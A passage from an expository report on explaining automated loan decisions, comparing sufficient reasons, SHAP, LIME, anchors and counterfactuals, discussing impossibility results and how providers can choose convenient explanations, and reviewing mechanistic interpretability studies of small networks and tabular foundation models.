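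With more inputs, a program can find one sufficient reason without checking every set. It tries to drop each of the applicant's facts in turn, as Cavalcante and Rocha's method does with words:

1. Without the guarantor, rows 3 and 4 remain. The model refuses both, so the guarantor can go.
2. Without the debt as well, rows 1 to 4 remain. The model approves two of them, so the debt must stay.
3. Without the income instead, rows 3, 4, 7 and 8 remain. The model approves row 7, so the income must stay.

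The developer of a real model translates it into formulas and, at each step, uses an automated solver to check whether any possible input shares these facts but leads to a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the result holds for every possible applicant, and LIME and SHAP offer no comparable guarantee.

Changing only income or only debt can reverse the refusal, and these are the smallest counterfactual changes. A sufficient reason must include at least one input from each of them, or the refusal could still be reversed. Létoffé and colleagues explain that a program can therefore derive all the sufficient reasons from all the smallest changes, and vice versa. An input that appears in no sufficient reason, such as the guarantor, is called irrelevant to the decision.

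The amount of computation a proof needs depends heavily on the kind of model. In a decision tree, a program can find the smallest changes quickly. Cavalcante and Rocha could run these checks on whole citation networks because their model's scores are weighted sums. In a network of threshold neurons, the number of on/off patterns a solver may have to consider can double with each neuron. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of model. Therefore, no fast method is likely to always give irrelevant inputs a score of zero.

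The guarantee can also make reasons long, because it covers combinations of facts that no real person has. One decision may also have several sufficient reasons. The model approves the person in row 1, and both "steady income and low debt" and "low debt and a guarantor" are sufficient reasons for that decision. A lender could truthfully give either one.

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME proposed in 2018, use statistics instead of proof. An anchor is a rule that gives the right outcome for most people who meet its conditions. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a search that builds rules from random samples and looks for high precision and coverage. Precision is the share of people meeting the conditions who get the stated outcome, and coverage is the share of all people who meet the conditions. Among the lender's eight equally likely applicants, "refuse if debt is high" has 75% precision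 and 50% coverage. "Refuse if income is steady and debt is high" has 100% precision and 25% coverage.

If 80% of applicants have a steady income, the precision of the shorter rule rises to 90%. A lender satisfied with that precision would tell the applicant only about the debt. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works where a proof would take too long. But here it omits the applicant's steady income, which is what makes the refusal odd.

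### The dispute over irrelevant inputs

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that scores like the guarantor's mislead people. They examined all 65,534 yes/no models that have four yes/no inputs and an output that varies, and calculated the scores for all sixteen possible cases in each. In 99.67% of the models, an irrelevant input had a nonzero score in at least one case. In 61.7%, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant input had the highest score, ignoring signs.

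These percentages include every model in which the problem occurs even once. The figures are less alarming when counted by decision. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at most about 10% of decisions and came first in at most 0.2%. The refusal in row 3 shows only the mildest form of the problem, since the guarantor's score is smaller than the other two.

Létoffé and colleagues give a more serious example, a model with two yes/no inputs that predicts an amount. If the first input is "yes", the output is 1 whatever the second input is. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". Suppose both are "yes". The average output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 once the first input is known and 1.25 if only the second is known. The scores are

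first input = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

second input = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The first input determines the output but gets a score of zero, and all the credit goes to the second input, which has no effect. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such results to averaging over cases that have no bearing on the decision. A designer can change the outputs for those cases to give the inputs almost any scores without changing the decision.

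One fair objection is that researchers chose these models to make a point. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answer in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a single counterexample refutes a theory, and they also tested two decision trees published by others. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of the 768 possible cases. For one patient, the absence of a certain rash scored −0.143, more than three times the size of the scores for vomiting and place of residence, although only those two appeared in any sufficient reason. The rate of such misrankings was 16.8% in the other tree and ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% in five decision graphs built from public data. For the graphs, they treated all combinations of inputs as equally likely, which isn't true among real patients or borrowers, so the rates might differ in practice.

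Another objection is that the two methods measure different things, so disagreement between them isn't an error. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that if a decisive input can score zero, they can't think of any interpretation of the scores that wouldn't mislead people. They quote an influential 2010 paper's promise that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would score zero.

That promise is ambiguous. Shapley's formula guarantees a score of zero only for an input that never changes the output for anyone, and the lender's guarantor decides the outcome for people without a steady income. *Null importance* likewise distinguishes what an input adds when all the others are known from what it adds on average over all subsets of them. The score of +0.125 is correct as an average. But if the lender wrote "your guarantor helped your application", the applicant would think this was about their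 own refusal, and it would be false. So the criticism seems right about reasons given to individuals, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless to a developer who wants a rough idea of what affects a model's output.

Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends that sort of use. The article uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting SHAP and similar methods because nobody has defined exactly what they should measure, but it accepts such criticisms as guidance for research.

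The critics have kept Shapley's formula but based v(S) on sufficient sets instead of averages. In the simplest version, a set of facts is worth 1 if it settles the outcome and 0 if it does not. For the applicant in row 3, income and debt then score 0.5 each and the guarantor scores 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions that other researchers have proposed replacements, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. The simple version solves the problem of the guarantor, but it requires the same computationally demanding proofs as sufficient reasons. It also removes the minus signs, so the applicant can no longer see that the income counted against them.

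### Which answer the lender would give

A lender that can choose which explanation to give has several reasons to cite the applicant's debt. SHAP ranks debt first, the counterfactual about debt gives the applicant something to act on, and a refusal over high debt surprises nobody. The explanation would be true, and the applicant would have no reason to question it.

The counterfactual about income is useless as advice, but it shows that the applicant's income counted against them, which gives them grounds for complaint. The sufficient reason also includes income, but most readers would probably take "steady income and high debt" to mean that the debt outweighed the income. Despite their faults, SHAP and LIME make the oddity easier to notice by giving income a negative score, provided the lender reports the scores and the kernel width hasn't hidden the effect.

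A simple safeguard would require lenders to disclose every change to a single input that would reverse a refusal, including changes nobody would want to make. For a model with thirty yes/no inputs, this takes thirty runs per refusal. The rule would prevent lenders from disclosing only the most convenient change, though it would miss reversals that require two changes at once.

### Letting the applicant ask

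*ReasonX* describes a tool that lets users decide which questions to ask. It works on a decision tree, which may be the lender's model or a surrogate for it. The program translates each path through the tree into conditions on the inputs, and the user adds others. A solver then finds the cases that satisfy all of them. The conditions can involve sums, such as a limit on a person's total debts, and users can use one answer in their next question.

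Suppose the tool uses the two-level tree that matches the lender's model exactly. If the applicant asked how to get the loan while keeping their steady income, the tool would return low debt. If they asked how to get it with high debt, it would return having a guarantor and no steady income. If they asked how to get it with both steady income and high debt, it would find no solution.

Users can also leave unknown facts unspecified. For example, someone with a steady income and high debt who doesn't yet know whether a friend will act as guarantor could learn that the model would refuse them either way. That would help people plan before they apply.

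If the tree is a surrogate, however, the answers are about the surrogate. Suppose the lender had given the tool the rule "approve if debt is low", which is correct about the applicant in row 3. The tool would find no way for anyone with high debt to be approved, although the model approves the person in row 7. *ReasonX* measures confidence at the end of each path by the share of cases on which the tree and the model agree. That share would be 75% on the high-debt path, so the applicant could see that the answer might be wrong, but not that giving up their income would have got them the loan.

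## How much explanations of single decisions reveal about the rule

Someone who receives an explanation of one refusal may hope to learn how the lender treats other people. If the model has only three yes/no inputs, we can count how many possible rules they can exclude. The model can approve or refuse each of the eight possible applicants, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The applicant in row 3 knows the model refused them, which excludes half of the rules and leaves 128.

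Suppose the lender adds that "steady income and high debt" is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The applicant can infer that the model also refuses the person in row 4, who shares both facts. Neither fact is sufficient alone, so the model must approve at least one of rows 1 and 2, and at least one of rows 7 and 8. That leaves three possibilities for each pair. Rows 5 and 6 remain open, with four possibilities between them:

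3 × 3 × 4 = 36

The same kind of count works for the other explanations, if the applicant knows that all eight rows are equally likely:

| What the applicant knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 |
| The refusal | 128 |
| The refusal and the counterfactual "with low debt, you would have received the loan" | 64 |
| The refusal and the anchor "refuse if debt is high", with 75% precision | 48 |
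| The refusal and the sufficient reason "steady income and high debt" | 36 |
| The refusal and the exact SHAP scores of all three inputs | 1 |

So every explanation eliminates some of the possible rules. The SHAP scores eliminate all but the lender's, because no other rule gives this applicant −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. Nobody could see that by looking at the scores, but a short program that tried all 128 rules would find it.

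Explanations of single decisions can easily reveal the rule when there are only a few possible combinations of inputs. With thirty yes/no inputs, SHAP gives an applicant only thirty scores, far too few to determine the outcomes for all other possible applicants. If the inputs include amounts of money, the number of possible rules is practically unlimited, and an applicant may be able to exclude some of them yet learn nothing about anyone else's outcome.

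### Measuring what an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, which also works for infinite sets of functions. It measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. In each round, we draw some cases at random and flip a coin to label each one an approval or a refusal. The function in the set that best matches these labels scores 1 if it matches all of them and 0 if it matches half. The complexity of the set is the average score over many rounds. It is 1 for a set that can reproduce any pattern of flips, while a set with only one function scores 0.

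If each round draws one row of the lender's table, the full set of 256 rules scores 1. Once the applicant knows about the refusal, no remaining rule can match a coin that lands on approval for row 3, so the score falls to 7/8. The sufficient reason also fixes row 4, which lowers the score to 6/8.

An explanation is *informative*, on this definition, if the functions that fit both the decision and the explanation are less complex than those that fit the decision alone. An explanation can exclude a few functions and still not be informative. For example, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's output changes with each input at the applicant's exact data. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that it is zero excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly at the applicant's data, and the remaining trees fit noise as well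 as the full set does.

By this definition, an explanation can also be perfectly faithful to the model and reveal nothing about its rule. For example, "The model refused you because its output was a refusal" is accurate, but it rules out none of the rules that could have produced the refusal.

### Which explanations fail, and among which models

The results depend on what the recipient already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues express this knowledge as a class of functions to which the model must belong, and they prove results for several classes:

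| Explanation | Not informative among | Informative among |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with limited slopes that change only gradually; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | decision trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |
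| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions; all differentiable functions | decision trees up to a fixed depth |

The proofs rely on the flexibility of a large class. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that they would have received the loan with €2,000 less debt. A tree of unlimited depth can give that altered applicant a tiny branch of its own and still fit any random assignment of decisions to everyone else. The applicant has learned the decision at one point, and the probability that another person matches that point exactly is zero.

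The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP averages over the whole population. Its scores nevertheless depend only on the overall average and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If amounts such as income and debt are measured precisely enough, hardly anybody else shares one. A deep tree can therefore treat the rest of the population in any way at all without changing the scores. SHAP fails even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each input. It calculates each input's contribution correctly there, but the applicant learns only what their own income contributed, not what an income one euro higher would contribute.

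An explanation can also be uninformative when the model is simple overall. Suppose a credit score rises steadily with income but has tiny, steep fluctuations from one euro to the next. The gradient at the applicant's income then reflects the fluctuations and may be negative even though the score rises with income overall. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for such "noisy linear" functions, whereas the output and gradient at a single point determine the whole function if it is exactly linear. LIME approximates a gradient, so it probably has similar problems when its neighbourhood is very small, although the proof covers only the gradient itself.

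### Limits on the model and guarantees for a neighbourhood

A developer can make these explanations informative by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of a tree. A tree with at most ten levels of yes/no questions has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints. Fitting the refused applicant uses one endpoint and fitting the counterfactual uses another, leaving 1,022 for everyone else instead of 1,023. This small reduction is enough for the explanation to count as informative, but the explanation hardly describes the rule. Passing the test therefore proves very little, although failing it is a serious problem. Günther and colleagues accept that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

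Alternatively, a developer could certify an explanation for a whole neighbourhood, for example by reporting the gradient together with a radius within which it is guaranteed to change only slowly. Among functions with limited slopes, this is informative, although the gradient alone is not. An anchor with 100% precision also carries a guarantee, because it settles the outcome for everyone who meets its conditions. So does the closest counterfactual, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same outcome as the applicant. Both are informative even among trees of any depth. However, programs that search for counterfactuals usually stop at a nearby case without proving that it is the closest.

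A sufficient reason, like a perfect anchor, holds without exception. But a reason that gives exact values, such as an income of €31,250 and a debt of €8,000, applies to almost nobody except the person whose decision it explains. A sufficient reason reveals something about the rule only if it uses ranges, such as debt above €7,500, and a solver proves that the outcome is the same throughout them.

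The most obvious reply to the negative results is that trained models are not arbitrary functions. A lender's random forest has a definite depth, and training may favour smooth functions over wildly varying ones. This is fair, but whoever claims that the model is simple then has to show it. Applicants can't assume an undisclosed limit on the model's complexity, and "probably smooth" is a weak basis for telling someone why they were refused a loan. In some fields, such limits may reduce accuracy only slightly. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers whose gradients change only gradually.

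Another objection is that applicants only want to know about their own case. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods themselves examine how the model treats other cases, and that nobody can judge a method by a single explanation. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because a counterfactual about debt can be true and help someone get a loan even if it is uninformative in the technical sense. The theorem rules out using the counterfactual to learn how the lender treats people in general, which is what planners, auditors and citizens need. The result doesn't depend on bad faith, since it applies equally to developers trying to understand their own models. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their current form, could be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

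### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

In an earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask a narrower question, whether someone can tell from an input's score how the model's output would change if that input changed a little. They consider attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the applicant.

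Completeness causes the trouble, as a model with a single input shows. Suppose a model looks only at savings, gives an applicant with €5,000 a 40% chance of approval, and gives all applicants a 60% chance on average. The score for savings has to be

0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

The score compares the applicant with the whole population, not with someone who has slightly more savings, so it is the same whether the chance rises or falls just above €5,000. It therefore can't show whether saving a little more would help, though the applicant will probably conclude that it would.

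Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general by treating the user as someone running a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to decide from the score whether the output falls or rises as the input increases. Specificity is the user's guaranteed success rate among models of the first sort, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate among the second. Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both. However the user reads the scores,

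specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. It requires inputs that can take many values and a class of models flexible enough to bend, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. The lender's three-input model is too simple for the theorem to apply, and so are linear models, which attributions describe correctly.

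The theorem is about guarantees, so scores might still work well on the models people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions showed in which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images, and nobody could have known beforehand where they would succeed. Local methods may suit these tasks better because the tasks concern small changes.

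Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that relied on the scores in this way. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Decisions about who may join a trial could depend on that inference, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it.

They suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A computer can do this quickly, but the runs require access to the model, which applicants don't have.

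*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which attribution fails for very simple functions if even one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. Group scores would suit the refusal in row 3, where income and debt together determine the outcome.

### Methods that disagree

The theorems do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made early measurements in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

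Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has twenty inputs, and it tended to grow with the complexity of the model. But on images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches almost identically. When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

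*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent study of credit risk, finds a milder version of the problem. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, and the reported correlation of 0.43 means that they put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and the other eight in opposite orders. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. These rankings cover the model as a whole, and eight inputs are too few to rule out chance, so the result shows less about single refusals than Krishna and colleagues' figures do. Still, whether home ownership came first or eleventh would matter a great deal to a lender that has to give its principal reasons.

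Developers can reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between the methods one of the goals of training, with an adjustable weight. This agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the developer has trained the model to produce it. The agreement would be more reassuring if the training had also made the model simpler.

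### Explanations that change with small differences

Two applicants with almost the same data and the same outcome may receive quite different explanations. Recent studies find that this is common but differ on how severe it is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, and LIME more stable than scores derived from DiCE's counterfactuals, which were sometimes barely more stable than random scores. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested neural networks on bank and home-equity loan data. SHAP and LIME both scored below 0.50 on average, which the paper treats as a sign of high instability, so it excluded them from its main analysis.

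The stability of an explanation depends on the model being explained as well as the explanation method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses a stability score that penalises changes among the top-ranked inputs most heavily. On German credit data, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.65 for XGBoost, which also combines many decision trees.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it looks like transparency without providing any. This argument doesn't apply when the variation reflects a real difference between the cases, as it does in rows 3 and 4 of the lender's table. The two people differ only in whether they have a guarantor, and the model refuses both, yet the SHAP score for a steady income is −0.25 in row 3 and 0 in row 4. Without the income, the model would approve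 the first person and still refuse the second, a difference that identical explanations would have hidden.

A low stability score therefore proves an explanation bad only if the researcher also checks whether the model's behaviour changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a careful check that replaces exact ages with age bands, records how far the model's predictions move, and compares the shift in each explanation with the shift caused by rerunning the explanation method with different random numbers. Variation between reruns, which LIME's random copies can cause, is hard to defend.

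### Opposed interests

Developers debugging a model have good reason to look for the most revealing explanation, but a lender explaining a refusal has less, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their case against post-hoc explanations on this conflict of interests in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. (Two of them, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, also co-wrote the paper containing the informativeness theorem.) They argue that the law mostly demands explanations where interests conflict, while research on explanation methods mostly assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

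The provider has several choices to make, and each can change the explanation:

- *The method and its settings.* Four methods gave one person in an income data set markedly different attributions. Even a single method may offer a wide choice. With a common black box trained on German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
- *The model.* On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a person on whom they agreed. In another experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.
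- *The reference data.* SHAP compares the applicant with a population that the provider selects.

The last choice can look harmless, as the lender's model shows. Suppose the lender compares the applicant in row 3 only with other people who have a steady income, perhaps arguing that they are the most similar. Everyone in the comparison then has the same income status, and the model's decisions about them depend only on debt. SHAP gives debt a score of −0.5 and the other two inputs 0. The explanation no longer shows what is odd about the refusal, although the lender has made no false statement and no arithmetic mistake.

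Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations, but Bordt and colleagues think that providers' ordinary freedom to choose among explanations is enough to defeat the law's purpose. They argue that a decision by a complicated model has no unique true reason, so nobody can show that one plausible explanation is more correct than another. An applicant who suspects that the provider chose a bad explanation therefore has no standard to appeal to.

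This claim is too strong for some kinds of explanation. The applicant in row 3 has exactly one sufficient reason, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Where a decision has several sufficient reasons, all of them are true, and so are all of the hundred counterfactuals. The lender can choose which of these to disclose, but a regulator can limit that choice by specifying what must be disclosed, such as every change to a single input that would reverse the decision. Attributions are harder to regulate this way, because the regulator would have to prescribe the method, the settings and the reference data, and couldn't show that its choices were right.

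Bordt and colleagues recommend that an outside examiner ignore the lender's explanations. An examiner who can run the model to check them can also test it directly for discrimination, using data they choose. That is good advice for an authority, but the applicant has only the explanation. Leonelli points out that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. The refusal would stand even if the applicant proved that the approximation was poor.

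A sufficient reason gives the applicant and the examiner a claim they can test against other decisions. If the lender states that it refuses everyone with a steady income and high debt, a single approved borrower with both would prove the statement false. With a SHAP chart, the examiner could only repeat the calculation, and would get the same scores if they used the lender's reference data.

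## Reading the rule from inside the network

Someone with access to a network's weights can observe and change its intermediate computations. Mechanistic interpretability uses this access to work out how the network computes its outputs. If it succeeded on a lender's model, it would answer Rudin's objection that a surrogate fitted only to a model's outputs may match them while relying on different facts.

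### Finding, proposing and altering

The three-neuron network that computes the lender's rule is small enough to illustrate the method. Neuron A outputs 1 when I + D exceeds 1.5, neuron B outputs 1 when G − I exceeds 0.5, and the third neuron approves the loan if A or B outputs 1. Suppose a researcher can observe and change the neurons but doesn't yet know what they do.

1. *Find the parts that matter.* The researcher forces B to output 0 and runs all eight applicants. The network now refuses the people in rows 5 and 7, whom it approved before, and treats everyone else the same.
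2. *Propose what they compute.* The people in rows 5 and 7 both have a guarantor, so B might detect guarantors. Or it might detect guarantors only for people without a steady income.
3. *Alter them and check the prediction.* The researcher runs the person in row 7, records B's output and copies it into the run for the applicant in row 3. If B simply detected guarantors, it would have the same output for both people and the copy would change nothing. If B detects guarantors only for people without an income, the refusal should turn into an approval, and it does.

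A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can test a part by switching it off, called ablation, or by replacing its value with one from another run, called an interchange intervention. These tests show what the output depends on inside the network, which a count of matching outputs can't show.

The example is easy because B is connected directly to the inputs, so a hypothesis about it can be stated in terms of income and guarantors. In a large network, most neurons are connected only to other neurons, and someone has to think of the right hypothesis before anyone can test it.

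### An addition algorithm recovered

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the algorithm that a small network had learned for addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these first, and got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

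The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. For each of a few frequencies k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for b.
2. It combines them using standard identities, such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

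With k = 1 alone, the scores would barely separate neighbouring answers, since the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with this sum, the network's error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A wrong account would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

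However, the researchers knew beforehand that the network computed a + b modulo 113. In Creel's terms, they already had functional transparency and gained structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the network carries out the rule. With a black box lending model, nobody knows the rule beforehand.

The success also depended on choosing the right mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that learned to multiply instead of add. Their weights seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. The pattern became simple when analyzed with frequencies suited to multiplication, and it showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition by taking a kind of logarithm. An analyst who finds no readable rule in a network may have looked for it in the wrong terms. In lending, analysts have no branch of mathematics they can use to identify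 the right terms.

A result about one network also doesn't automatically apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that networks trained under different settings learned to add in different ways, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover them all. A lender that retrains its model every year might have to repeat the whole analysis unless a similarly abstract description held for each version.

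### Models that predict from a table of past cases

Networks that process tables are closer to the high-stakes decisions this report considers. A tabular foundation model receives a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, and predicts the new case's outcome without any training on that table. A lender could give it records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid, and add an applicant as the last row.

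In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues at the bank Morgan Stanley (2026) examined whether three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, reach their predictions in the same way. The three are about equally accurate. The researchers used 49 data sets for predicting a class, including two on credit and several on medical diagnosis, and ten for predicting an amount.

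They don't. In TabPFNv2, the tenth of twelve layers gives each past case a weight, called attention, and most of the weight goes to a handful of cases. Biloš and colleagues propose that the model takes a weighted vote:

share of the vote for an outcome = sum of the weights of the past cases with that outcome

If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third repaid, the vote is 70% for repayment. The same rule fits Mitra best.

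TabICLv2 follows a different rule. Its last layer represents each case as a list of numbers. The proposed rule averages the lists of all past borrowers who repaid, and separately those of all who defaulted, then assigns the applicant to the group whose average is closer to the applicant's own list. Biloš and colleagues call these averages prototypes.

They set four criteria for calling a rule faithful:

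1. The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. The rule's accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. The rule and the model agree well on individual cases, with a score of at least 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two classes are equally common, this means agreeing on 90% of cases.
4. The rule still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

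By their count, the vote is faithful to TabPFNv2 on 40 of the 49 data sets and the prototype rule to TabICLv2 on 43. An appendix reveals that these counts cover only the first two criteria. The averages over all 49 data sets are less favourable to the vote:

| Model | Proposed rule | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | weighted vote | 0.854 | 0.804 | 5.0 |
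| Mitra | weighted vote | 0.860 | 0.815 | 4.5 |
| TabICLv2 | nearest prototype | 0.864 | 0.854 | about 1 |

The appendix defines the second criterion as an average over all 49 data sets. By that definition, the vote fails for TabPFNv2. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that Mitra's gap of 4.5 points is too large but don't draw the same conclusion about TabPFNv2's larger gap.

The count of 40 can still be right, because the errors may be concentrated in a few data sets. A gap of 5 points on average over 49 data sets adds up to 245 points. If 40 of them have gaps of no more than 3 points, they contribute at most 120, so the other nine must have an average gap of at least 14 points:

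(245 − 120) ÷ 9 ≈ 14

The vote matches the model least closely on data sets with many classes, such as images of the ten digits, where the correlation between them averages 0.80. With two classes, as in most loan decisions, the correlation averages 0.93, and it is about 0.97 on both credit data sets. So the vote is probably a good summary of the model for the uses that matter here, though the paper's overall verdict on TabPFNv2 is too generous.

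Probabilities can be highly correlated without matching. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was about 0.04 for both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, but 0.20 for the vote and 0.46 for the prototype rule. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted default risk would therefore learn little about its rates from either rule.

### The intervention on the vote

To test whether TabPFNv2 relies on a weighted vote, Biloš and colleagues made its tenth layer give every past case the same weight. If it does rely on one, it should then predict the most common outcome. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, almost exactly the accuracy of always choosing the most common outcome.

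This is good evidence that the model needs those weights, but another test showed that it needs other parts too. Disabling one of the other processing steps, in any layer, also reduced accuracy to below 0.5. Biloš and colleagues call the weights "necessary but not sufficient". Their fourth criterion is more demanding because it requires the rule to hold when only the parts named in it are left intact, whereas equalising the weights disables the part named in the voting rule.

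They also swapped the rules between the models. The prototype rule lost 33 points of accuracy on TabPFNv2's representations, and the vote lost 40 points on TabICLv2's. Yet the two models give the same label in 93.4% of cases, so agreement on outputs is a poor guide to how a model works. The vote, which was taken from inside TabPFNv2, matches that model's own label in only 87.4% of cases. TabICLv2 therefore predicts TabPFNv2's decisions better than the vote does, even though it works differently.

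When TabICLv2 predicts a number instead of a class, the prototype rule fails and no simple rule reproduces its predictions, although cases with similar representations tend to get similar predictions. A lender that used this version to set credit limits would have no rule to report.

### Contesting a vote among past cases

If a lender told a refused applicant that its model takes a vote among past borrowers, weighted by a similarity the model has learned, the applicant could ask which borrowers had the most weight and whether their records were correct. Errors in those records can make the model less accurate. When Biloš and colleagues reversed the recorded outcomes of the 15% of past cases most similar to the others, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell by 3.7 points, more than that of an ordinary neural network trained on the same faulty records. Courts and their critics argue about precedents similarly,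 by disputing whether an earlier case is really like the present one.

To dispute that, the applicant would have to know what makes two borrowers similar. Suppose the applicant is in row 3 and three past borrowers, in rows 1, 4 and 7, each differ from the applicant in one input. The borrowers in rows 1 and 7 repaid, and the one in row 4 defaulted. If every input counts equally, the vote is two to one for approval. If guarantors hardly count towards similarity, the borrower in row 4, who differs from the applicant only on that input, gets nearly all the weight and the applicant is refused. Both models fit the description "a vote by similarity", but the applicant's complaint depends on which one the lender uses.

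Biloš and colleagues made some progress in identifying the similarity. Differences in the raw data explain on average 22% of the variation in TabPFNv2's weights, distances between the model's own representations of the cases explain 48%, and four measures of distance combined explain 60%. But the representations come from an earlier layer and are lists of numbers that nobody has translated into facts about borrowers, so they need explaining too.

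The same vote also applies to credit records and tumour measurements, so it can't contain anything about debt. It resembles the learning algorithm, which a lender could publish without revealing how it treats applicants. The vote describes how the model gets from past cases to a prediction, but it doesn't give the rule about income, debt and guarantors.

Biloš and colleagues present the rules as simple, testable descriptions of how the model's outputs relate to its inputs, "not claims about internal computation". This is more modest than the intervention results might suggest, and it matters legally because the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A company could hardly cite this study as proof that its model applies a vote.

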